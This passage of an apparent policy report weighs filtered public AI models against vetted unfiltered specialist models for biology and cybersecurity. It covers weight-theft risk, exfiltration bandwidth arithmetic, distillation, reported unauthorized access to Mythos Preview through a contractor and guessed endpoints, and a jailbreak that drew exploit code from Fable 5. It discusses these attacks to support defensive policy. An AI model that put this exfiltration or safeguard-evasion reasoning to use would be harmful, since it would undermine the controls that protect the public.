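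Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to perhaps a few dozen people, but others thought this unnecessary or impossible. A small team could run a model with a few thousand users, but running the company's main product with so few people would be much harder.

However, the second model also gives thieves more places to look. The developer has to store, back up, test and update it, and each of those jobs can leave another copy behind. RAND lists forgotten, less secure copies as a separate route to the weights and notes that one such copy can defeat an otherwise thorough system. The removed text is another target, because a thief could use it to retrain the public model.

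Running the unfiltered model at customer sites probably adds the most to the risk of theft or leakage. A drug company may refuse to send data on unpatented molecules to an outside server, and a government laboratory may need the model on a network with no internet connection. In both cases, the developer would have to hand over the weights and rely on the customer to protect them. A classified government network may well be safer than the developer's own, since RAND's SL5 calls for protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence. But RAND also lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security.

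Confidential computing could eventually make it safer to keep the weights at customer sites. The weights stay encrypted while the model runs, and the processor decrypts them only for software the developer has approved, so the customer can use the model but can't easily copy it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a strategic next step for weight security, but in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for commercial use.

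### Comparing one model with two

The risk from theft is the chance that someone steals a model times the harm the stolen copy adds to what the thief could already do. For one unfiltered model serving everyone, this is

p × H

For a pair, it is

p_f × H_f + p_s × H_s

where p_f and H_f belong to the filtered public model and p_s and H_s to the specialist model. If the specialist model knows as much as the single model would have, H_s equals H.

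The table uses invented figures, with H set at 100. The single model and the filtered model each have a 5% chance of theft in a year. A well-guarded specialist model has a 1% chance at the developer's site and a further 2% at each customer site that holds a copy.

| Arrangement | Public model | Specialist model | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfiltered model | 5% × 100 | None | 5.0 |
| Pair, specialist at one site | 5% × 20 | 1% × 100 | 2.0 |
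| Pair, specialist also at three customer sites | 5% × 20 | 6.8% × 100 | 7.8 |
| Pair, specialist at one site, filtering easy to undo | 5% × 80 | 1% × 100 | 5.0 |

If a stolen filtered model would do a fifth as much harm as a stolen unfiltered one, the pair is safer than a single unfiltered public model as long as the chance of the specialists' unfiltered model being stolen stays below 4%. Keeping copies at three customer sites is enough to push that chance above 4%, even though theft is less likely at each site than from the public service.

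The last row may be more realistic for a small model, since a thief with suitable data could probably retrain a filtered version for less than $100 in computing. For a frontier model, H_f is a guess.

For hacking, H_f is likely to stay high whatever the developer filters, because the public model has to be good at programming. The pair therefore offers more protection against theft for biology than for cybersecurity.

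Attackers will also choose their target according to what each model can do. Someone who wants help with a virus will ignore the public model and concentrate on the unfiltered one, so it could be more likely to be stolen than you would expect from the small number of servers that hold it. A rival company or foreign government that wants a powerful general model will still try to steal the public one.

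The public record of past thefts is too incomplete to show how likely a theft is. RAND notes that the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years, and national security experts told its team that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How long the weights take to leave

A large model's size gives the developer some protection because the weights take time to copy out. If the connection out of a secure system is limited to b bits a second, copying out a file of S bytes takes 8S/b seconds. At 10 megabits a second, one terabyte takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. If the hazardous knowledge is stored in an add-on a tenth that size, such as an adapter or one of GRAM's modules, copying out the add-on takes about 22 hours.

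Copying the full terabyte at the limit takes nine days, and a security team might well notice unusual traffic for that long. Copying the add-on takes less than a day, so a thief could start on a Saturday morning and finish before anyone is back at work. A patient thief could use only a tenth of the limit, so that the transfer blends in with the model's ordinary answers. The full terabyte would then take three months, but the add-on would take only nine days.

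A terabyte is a reasonable size for the example. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At one byte per weight, copying it out under the same limit would take 26 days. The thief could halve that time by first storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, but this usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

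A low limit on outbound data suits a specialist model much better than a public one. Suppose each user receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. A thousand vetted users online at once need 1.6 megabits a second, well under the limit. A million public users need 1.6 gigabits a second, and a limit that high would let a thief copy out a terabyte in 83 minutes. The company would spread those users over many sites and limit each site separately. But it would then have more copies to guard, and a thief with access to several sites could take a different part of the weights from each.

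The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and badly hinder legitimate work. The calculation assumes the model sends only text, so a laboratory that wants large files, such as thousands of candidate protein structures, would need more bandwidth. A network limit also can't stop an insider from copying the weights to a portable drive, so RAND's SL4 bans devices near the machines that hold the weights.

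### When the filtered model is open-weight

An add-on is useless without the model it fits. If the developer keeps the filtered model private, a thief has to steal both files, which takes nine days for the larger one. If the filtered model is open-weight, the thief can download it legally and only has to steal the add-on.

Under the proposal to let vetted laboratories build specialist versions of open models such as Evo 2, a laboratory could train a small adapter on restricted virus data. The adapter file would then contain nearly everything that needs to be kept secret. The laboratory would have to guard it as carefully as it would guard the whole model, even though the file might be small enough to attach to an email.

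A developer could instead train a complete specialist copy, which would take longer to steal because it is larger, but this would give up the savings in storage and running costs that make add-ons attractive. It may be better to keep the add-on small and run it only on the developer's or the secure platform's machines, where a low output limit would cause little trouble.

### Leakage through accounts and answers

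Most people who want to misuse an unfiltered model will find an account easier to get than the weights. They can steal a password, borrow a colleague's login, or work for a contractor that has access. Someone misusing an account still faces the model's refusals and whatever monitoring the developer does, and loses access when the developer notices. A stolen account is therefore less harmful than stolen weights, but there are many more accounts to steal.

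Someone can also extract knowledge from the specialist model by training a second model on its answers. RAND includes this technique, distillation, among its 38 routes, and its experts agreed that nobody knew how well it would work. The second model learns only from the answers the first one gives, so if the specialist model refuses questions about weapons, the second won't learn those answers from it directly. Someone who steals the weights, however, can train the refusals away.

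RAND's SL3 limits how many answers one login can request. O'Brien and colleagues' simulated attack on filtered models used 305 million tokens of scientific papers, which gives a rough idea of how much output such a limit has to prevent. One account producing 50 tokens a second continuously would generate that much text in 71 days. With a limit of 100,000 tokens a day, it would need more than eight years. But 75 people at one organisation, each using their full allowance, would generate it in about six weeks, so the developer also has to monitor the organisation's total.

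The specialist model's answers could be less useful than papers because they contain errors, or more useful because the model has already compared the papers and drawn conclusions from them. A limit that stops large-scale copying does little to stop a user who needs only ten good answers.

A laboratory might distill the unfiltered model without malicious intent, training a small model on its answers because the small one is cheaper to run, then keeping it on an ordinary server where every student has an account. The developer can forbid this in the contract but may never learn of a violation.

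### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The best-documented failure so far involved unauthorized access to a model rather than stolen or leaked weights. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group was still using it regularly when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration.

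One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), security specialist Jeff Brown calls the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" and blames a contractor, predictable web addresses and shared credentials.

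Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The word "leaked" in the headline overstates what was reported if it suggests that the weights got out. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, but that claim comes from Bloomberg's source.

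Accounts differ on when the access ended. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed Bloomberg's statement that the group could still use the model. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, reports that Anthropic had revoked access. Both may be right, since Anthropic could have revoked it after Bloomberg spoke to its source.

Anthropic's checks on the 40 or so organisations it admitted, however careful, did not protect against people who came in through a supplier. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also said that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was the ease of this break-in.

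Anthropic could shut the group out because the model ran on systems the company could control. If the vendor had held its own copy of the weights and the group had taken it, revoking credentials would not have stopped the group from using the model. Two weeks would also have been long enough to transfer a terabyte under the 10-megabit-per-second limit.

### How long secrecy helps

A stolen specialist model adds less harm if a comparable one is free to download. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says a recent study by her team tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. The team found that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. Guerra says many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its safeguards.

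Estimates now put open models months behind closed ones. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, from March 2026, puts the average gap at roughly three months and says it is shrinking. Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 and, according to The Wire China, overtook it within a day on a ranking for building web interfaces, which is one narrow skill. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot itself says K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

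If free models lag by three months, a thief who takes a terabyte at a tenth of the limit would finish at about the time an equally good model became free. The developer would have kept its advantage until then. A thief who stole an add-on in 22 hours would share that advantage for almost the full three months.

The average may not hold for virology, and few developers publish enough to show whether it does. An open model can match a closed one at programming and still know less about viruses, especially if its developer filtered the training data. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one met all four of the testing standards they propose for such models, and most met none.

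General-purpose models could shorten the period further by helping people rebuild what a developer has withheld. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to imitate restricted biology tools using published papers and open software. The agents may also help users restore abilities that a developer filtered out.

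Keeping the weights secret also matters more against some attackers than others. Guerra says safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but won't slow a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme. Yet states are the attackers most able to steal a well-guarded model. A state that already employs weapons scientists might gain fairly little from the weights. The greater danger may be that it loses control of its copy or passes it to people who couldn't have stolen it themselves.

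For the same reason, RAND (2026) treats restricting access to models as one part of a larger defence. Only three of its nine proposed measures against AI-assisted biological attacks restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. The others include screening orders for biological materials and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. These would still work after a theft, because someone with a stolen model would have to obtain materials and do laboratory work before they could hurt anyone.

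How long a developer needs to guard a specialist model depends on the model's training data. If the model learned virology from published papers, another company can train its own model on the same papers and release the weights within months. A model trained on restricted measurements of dangerous viruses could keep its advantage for years, because open-weight developers wouldn't have the data.

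## Who gets access and who decides

The checks that companies run before they relax a model's restrictions suit large, well-run organisations, but many people who defend software and public health don't work for one. Requiring a company contract or a security department can exclude them even when nobody doubts their honesty.

### Defenders who don't fit the forms

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies build into their products. Since October 2026, these maintainers, independent researchers and people who hunt bugs for rewards have been able to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as individuals. Individual applicants need a paid subscription and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. They can get only Defence Access, the lowest of the three levels.

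That may be enough for a maintainer, since Defence Access covers checking whether a reported flaw is real. An independent researcher loses more, because developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. A testing firm can qualify with one recent credit for a published vulnerability, but a researcher working alone can't qualify with any number of credits.

A hospital is an organisation, but it may lack the security department that Anthropic expects of Red Team Access applicants. To get access for its own testers, it has to show that it runs a serious security program. It could do so with a recognised certificate, a paid bug bounty that has run for a year, or a legal security duty that applies to its sector. If it relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply instead. In August, Anthropic let customers scan their code with Mythos 5, but only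 on Enterprise plans.

Small laboratories face similar obstacles in biology. OpenAI's Special Access Program requires an existing service agreement, and its newer biology contract requires the laboratory to name someone to watch for insider threats. In a four-person laboratory, that person may be the one most able to misuse the model. OpenAI doesn't give detailed feedback to teams it turns down for Rosalind Biodefense, so a small laboratory may never learn which requirement it failed.

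Public-health bodies in poorer countries face all of this, along with price and nationality. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent reads 20 million tokens a day and writes 1 million. At Mythos 5.2's prices, that costs $200 a day, or $50,000 over 250 working days, which could exceed the salaries of several scientists at a public laboratory in a poor country. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so the same work would have cost about $156,000.

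Restrictions by country are harder to overcome with money. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their services only in countries on their lists. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to selected agencies of the US and allied governments, so a health ministry elsewhere has to apply alongside universities and companies. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal and regulatory environment, so it could reject an honest health agency because of its government's laws.

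### Giving defenders a head start

*Asymmetry by Design* (June 2025) offers developers a framework for "differential access", or arranging access to AI so that cyber defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It describes three options, with stricter ones for models that are better at hacking.

| Option | When it fits | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities, including those that open models already match | Everyone, or many defenders, with extra help for some | Early access and funding for start-ups that protect critical infrastructure |
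| Manage Access | Medium and higher risk | Vetted defenders, at several levels | Exploit writing for a large number of vetted researchers, with monitoring |
| Deny by Default | Abilities that could give a small group the hacking power of a state | A select few | A developer or government runs the model itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences |

A developer then ranks defenders by criticality, meaning how much damage would follow if their systems failed, and by maturity, meaning how secure they are and how well they can use AI tools. Makers of operating systems and large cloud companies come first because they rank high on both. Critical organisations with little capacity, such as many energy companies, share the top priority but need help. Independent researchers come second. They can work quickly and fix flaws that affect everyone, but they are numerous and hard to oversee.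 If a model suddenly became much more dangerous, they would be among the first to lose access.

The ranking is therefore designed to put Microsoft ahead of the lone researcher. This makes sense for Windows, since a repair reaches over a billion devices, but it is less convincing for software that no large company maintains. For researchers, the framework suggests a supervised environment where they can use the model without controlling it, much like the secure platforms that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data.

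For organisations such as water utilities and hospitals, the most useful option in the table may be the strictest one. A hospital doesn't need an account, a security certificate or a model if somebody else runs the test and hands over a list of repairs, but it does need someone to make them. An organisation that hasn't had time to secure its login settings won't gain much from a model that writes exploits. *Asymmetry by Design* reviews five attacks on critical infrastructure and attributes three entirely and two mostly to poor configuration. The Colonial Pipeline attackers in 2021, for example, got in through remote access that didn't require a second login factor.

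According to the framework, the main risk of strict access is that it can leave most defenders unprepared. If attackers steal a restricted model or wait for an open model to match it, defenders without access will face new attacks they have not practised against.

### Checking institutions and checking people

An institution can sign a contract, and the developer can take action against it if something goes wrong. One review of an institution can also cover dozens of users, but the developer may know very little about any of them.

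A developer that vets individuals rather than organizations knows who will use the model and can look at what each person has done. It can confirm a name with a photo ID, and a record of reported vulnerabilities proves skill and some history of handling flaws responsibly. Neither proves good intentions, but an employer's letterhead doesn't either. For cybersecurity, at least, a record that anyone can check online seems better evidence about a person than a year-old business registration.

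A developer could ask for either kind of evidence and compensate for the lack of the other. It might give a researcher without an employer the same permissions as a firm's tester, but with a lower daily limit and closer monitoring. NTI's framework for biology tools already partly does this, since it counts publications and conference talks as evidence of legitimacy.

Access could also come through sponsorship. A foundation that supports open-source projects could vouch for their maintainers, or a large university for a small laboratory it works with. The closest arrangement in Anthropic's rules is the managed service, in which an admitted firm's staff use Claude to do security work for a customer. The customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic is also accepting applications for security products that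 run on the model but don't let customers direct it. Either arrangement could serve a hospital, but not an independent researcher.

OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for access or security work. OpenAI lets accepted biodefense projects use GPT-Rosalind's API for free. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. For access, it directs maintainers to its Claude for Open Source program. In August it added a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. According to SecurityWeek, the fund is starting with a small number of larger grants. That favours projects with someone to write a proposal, and many volunteer projects have no one to do that.

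### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, effective immediately, to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

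Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same.

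Other reports pointed to the vetted users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says that officials worried about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributes the order to concerns that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Unlike a jailbreak, which exploits a fault in the public version's safeguards, a badly chosen partner is a fault in the vetting.

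The government hadn't published the order, so outsiders couldn't tell which concern had mattered most. They also weren't sure it was legal. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law on export controls, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that it applied, because a customer who uses a model over the internet doesn't receive a copy of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had often sent private letters requiring licences for chip exports to China, but never one this broad. It also reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

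More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they argued were hindering efforts to stop attacks (Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026)). In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress questioned what the order would mean for other AI developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

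Access came back in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Restored for a set of US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

The first to regain access were the American companies and government agencies that Lutnick listed in an annex to a second letter. They and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) that the listed organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the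 second letter did not restore access to Fable 5. For four days, therefore, the listed organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 remained closed to all customers.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him as saying a licence was "no longer required" for either model. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

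Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement also inconvenienced ordinary programmers. Mythos 5's other partners were still waiting for access, although none of them now needed a licence. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government on access for more of them, both American and foreign.

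### One company and one government

Security teams that relied on Mythos 5 lost access to it on a Friday evening for reasons unrelated to them. They could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to another company. But on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to American institutions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the US government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". A contract with a second American company protects a defender if the first company fails, but not if the US government restricts access to both companies' models.

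Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited the episode as a warning about relying on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. A foreign hospital or health ministry could keep an open-weight model in reserve, since nobody can switch off a copy it has already downloaded, but that model would probably be some months behind the best ones. Keeping copies of an unfiltered model in several allied countries would be a stronger guarantee of access, but each site would add to the risk of theft.

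Anthropic's choice to build both versions from one model may have made the interruption worse, because any jailbreak of the public version raises the fear that it exposes the restricted one. If the public model had been filtered, a jailbreak would have revealed less, and the government would have had a weaker reason to suspend it. This argument is stronger for biology than for hacking. It doesn't extend to the vetted users' access, because Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence would apply at least as strongly to an unfiltered model.

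Better identity checks might not have helped foreign defenders either. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off only foreigners. The interruption would have hurt fewer people, but the foreigners would have lost the support of American customers, their most influential allies.

### Who should set the admission rules

The best argument for letting the developer set the rules is that it knows the model, sees how people misuse it, and can respond in days. Anthropic built its new classifier in under three weeks, and in October it replaced a single level of cyber access with three. Few regulators could act that quickly. But the developer is also a business choosing its customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Applicants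 whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after a week, but the new application goes back to Anthropic.

A national regulator could apply the same rules to every developer and answer to courts and voters for them. It also has intelligence that companies lack. For example, a company's reviewer can confirm that a telecoms firm exists but may have no way to learn who secretly controls it. Anthropic says a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The June order was fast but had none of those qualities, so it is a stronger argument against secret letters than against regulation. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only one-off directives to use. The more lasting objection to a national regulator is that it works for its own country. A clinic in Nigeria has no vote in the United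 States and would probably get little attention from an American agency.

Professional bodies are better placed to judge people whom institutions overlook. A doctor's licence stays valid when she changes hospitals, and a security researcher could carry a similar credential from one AI company to another. For Red Team Access, Anthropic already accepts a testing accreditation from CREST or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. If a body of this kind vouched for individuals, a lone researcher with fifty credited vulnerabilities could seek access through it. Biology has no obvious equivalent, though, because its certificates mostly cover laboratory safety. A professional body also can't see what its members ask a model, and established members may not want to admit newcomers who compete with them.

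The case for an international scheme is strongest for disease. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 bird flu samples with the World Health Organization, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011, governments agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that receive flu viruses commit to giving something back, such as vaccines. On the same principle, a country that supplies virus data for a specialist model could reasonably ask for access to the model. An international body would also, in theory, be harder for one government to overrule, but the leading developers are American companies, and they would still have to obey an American export order even if the body had approved a foreign laboratory. The body would also have to decide what to do about member states that run weapons programs.

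Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over its large cybersecurity projects. It didn't propose giving that body control over admissions, the power that would matter most to excluded defenders.

Combining these answers is easier than choosing one. A government could publish who is barred and why, professional bodies could vouch for people, and the developer could handle accounts and monitoring. An outside panel could hear appeals, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. Protection against the government itself is the hardest part to provide, because any developer has to obey the law where it operates.

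### Incumbents first, or nobody at all

Restricted access can strengthen companies that are already strong. A security firm with Mythos can find flaws and build products that its rivals can't match. This remains a concern with Project Glasswing, because ten of the 11 organizations Anthropic chose for the launch are companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The other is the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits, 25 times what it donated to open-source security groups, although participants could use some of the credits to scan open-source code.

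The usual reply is that the alternative was to give no one access. That was a fair point in April, because Anthropic didn't think its safeguards were ready for a general release. People without access also benefited from the large companies' fixes. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the repair protects anyone who installs it.

But a shortage of places doesn't determine who should get them. The June expansion was an improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the new sectors, and cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic said that maintainers of critical open-source software would be among its next priorities. Then the export order interrupted access.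 When Mythos 5 returned, priority depended on nationality, so an American bank could regain access before a European hospital whose systems were in much worse condition.

By October, the reply was even weaker, because Anthropic was offering Defence Access to individuals, which shows that it could vet people without an institution. It also moved existing Glasswing members to Specialised Access, the highest level, without requiring new approval for current models, while new applicants face the joint review with the US government. Members admitted early therefore gained a lasting advantage, whatever the reason for their early admission. Newer entrants were admitted at lower levels. In August, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that a security company that hadn't been among the launch partners had been admitted.

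For hacking, companies no longer have to choose between giving access to a few large firms and giving it to nobody. Anthropic could let individuals with strong records apply for Red Team Access and limit how much they can do at first. In biology, where companies have much less experience of vetting, they may still have to choose between selective access and none. If OpenAI or Anthropic had to treat every qualified virologist alike tomorrow, it might well admit none of them.

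## Whether vetted access gives defenders back what filtering removes

The lost-knowledge objection covers several losses, and a specialist model behind an identity check makes up for some much better than others. The table assumes that a developer filters its public model, keeps an unfiltered one on its own servers, and gives people access to it roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

| Loss | Does vetted access restore it? | Main evidence |
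|---|---|---|
| Work by admitted specialists | Restored, if the specialist model learned all the removed material | Strong for a second full training run, indirect for a branched copy |
| Help for people who aren't admitted or don't know they need it | Untouched, apart from finished work that specialists pass on | Filtered models' answers to health questions |
| Harmless science close to the filtered subject | Partly restored | Small losses in biology, with virology largely unmeasured |
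| Emergencies in which a new user needs access within hours | Untouched, unless the user applied beforehand | Published decision targets of two days or more |
| Work on an open-weight model without a connection | Untouched | Retraining experiments on filtered models |

### Specialists with an account

An unfiltered model from a second full training run has learned the removed material, so a vetted virologist loses nothing to the filter. The evidence is less direct for a specialist copy branched from the filtered model, because neither Roland and colleagues nor the protein team tested a chatbot on a virologist's work.

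A vetted biologist may still have some requests blocked, because OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what the biologists they admit can do with their models. Filtering the public model doesn't cause these blocks, since a company with a single model and the same rules would block the same requests.

### People who never apply

Vetted access does not directly help people who fail the check or never apply. Rathi and Radford's work on medicine suggests how much these people could lose. The researchers gave common health search questions to models trained with and without medical text, and had another language model judge the answers. Answers from the token-filtered models were about ten times less correct and four times less coherent and relevant than those from the unfiltered model. The filtered models still followed ordinary instructions about as well, so someone who had used them for other subjects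 would have had little reason to distrust their medical answers. These figures are close to a worst case because the filter targeted all of medicine, while one aimed at pandemic viruses would leave most of it in place. Filtering whole documents instead of tokens also did less damage.

To apply for vetted access, a person first has to realise that the public model lacks something important. Fable's users see a notice when a weaker model takes over, but a filtered model gives no warning unless the developer trains it to. That may be feasible, since Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could learn selective refusal. A filtered model could also refer the user to a health agency or the access program instead of refusing.

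Software defenders outside the programs can recover more of what filtering removes, because someone else can do the sensitive part and give them the result, as Claude Security does for Enterprise customers. People on the free plan can't join the Cyber Verification Program, but according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, nobody needs it for everyday secure development. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also let the public model look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them.

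However, Fable has the same knowledge as Mythos, so Anthropic only relaxed a restriction when it allowed this. A filtered model would have to find flaws through its general programming skill. Opus 5's success at finding bugs is only weak evidence that this skill would be enough, because Opus 5 was probably trained on plenty of text about hacking.

### Science close to the filter

Biologists who work on topics close to the filtered material may get somewhat less accurate answers from the filtered model, as Glarou and Jaggi's biology scores suggest. The loss is probably largest for harmless virology questions, which O'Brien and colleagues left out when they tested for filtering's side effects.

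Vetted access could restore all of this for people who ask for it. But an immunologist would have to apply, wait and accept data retention without being able to tell what the public model lacks, and she might struggle to justify access to hazardous material. Leaving more immunology in the public model's training data would help her more.

### Emergencies and offline work

In an emergency, vetting causes the delay, because the unfiltered model is already running and a developer could open an account within minutes of approving someone. Even Anthropic's shortest target for a vetting decision is two days. If cases of a disease double every three days, they rise by about 60% in two days and 25-fold in two weeks. Faster access to a model wouldn't prevent most of that growth, but advice is more useful on the first day than on the fourteenth.

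In an emergency, advance approval would help the hospitals and health agencies that had already applied. For everyone else, a developer could let a national health agency vouch for a new user by phone, then open an account that expires after a few days. Attackers would try to impersonate the agency, so the developer should limit these accounts to the subject of the emergency and have a person read the conversations as they happen.

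If the virus were new, the unfiltered model wouldn't have trained on it either. Both models would need the first case reports and sequences in the prompt. The unfiltered model's advantage would be its training on related viruses.

Some users can't reach the developer's servers. A rural clinic may have no reliable connection, and a team responding to a break-in may have deliberately disconnected the network it is working on. The developer could give these users the unfiltered weights, but that would raise the risk of theft. Otherwise they have to use an open-weight model, and if it is a filtered one, its tamper resistance makes the missing knowledge harder to restore for legitimate users as well as attackers. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining tests suggest that a hospital is also unlikely to restore it by accident when adapting the model to its own documents.

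Sequence models are easier to repair because retraining them is cheap. An offline user of a language model can store a library of documents alongside it, or download an unfiltered open model from another developer, though that model is probably some months behind the best closed ones. If the open model is good, the user loses little to the filter, but the filter also does little to stop an attacker, who can download the same model.

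### Scores with and without safeguards

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the gap between their published scores doesn't measure the effect of filtering knowledge out of a public model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. That gap should disappear if Anthropic gave both models the same safeguards, whereas one caused by filtering would remain because the public model would never have learned the answers.

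The size of the 0.7-point gap depends on how often Fable's safeguards intervened and how much worse the result was:

gap = b × (m − f)

b is the share of tasks on which the safeguards intervened, m is Mythos's score on those tasks, and f is Fable's score on them, including any help from the fallback model. If Fable failed all of those tasks and Mythos scored its usual 75%, the safeguards intervened on about 1% of the test. If Fable scored only 20 points worse than Mythos on them, the safeguards intervened on 3.5%. On either assumption, the test contains little that Anthropic blocks, whereas the safeguards could intervene on nearly all of a virologist's tasks.

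Safeguards can also lower scores on tasks they aren't meant to cover. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The problem has probably shrunk, since Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests overall. Filtering might avoid some of these interruptions, because a public model that had never learned the hazardous material would need fewer classifiers. The Terminal-Bench gap is therefore not evidence against filtering and could support it.

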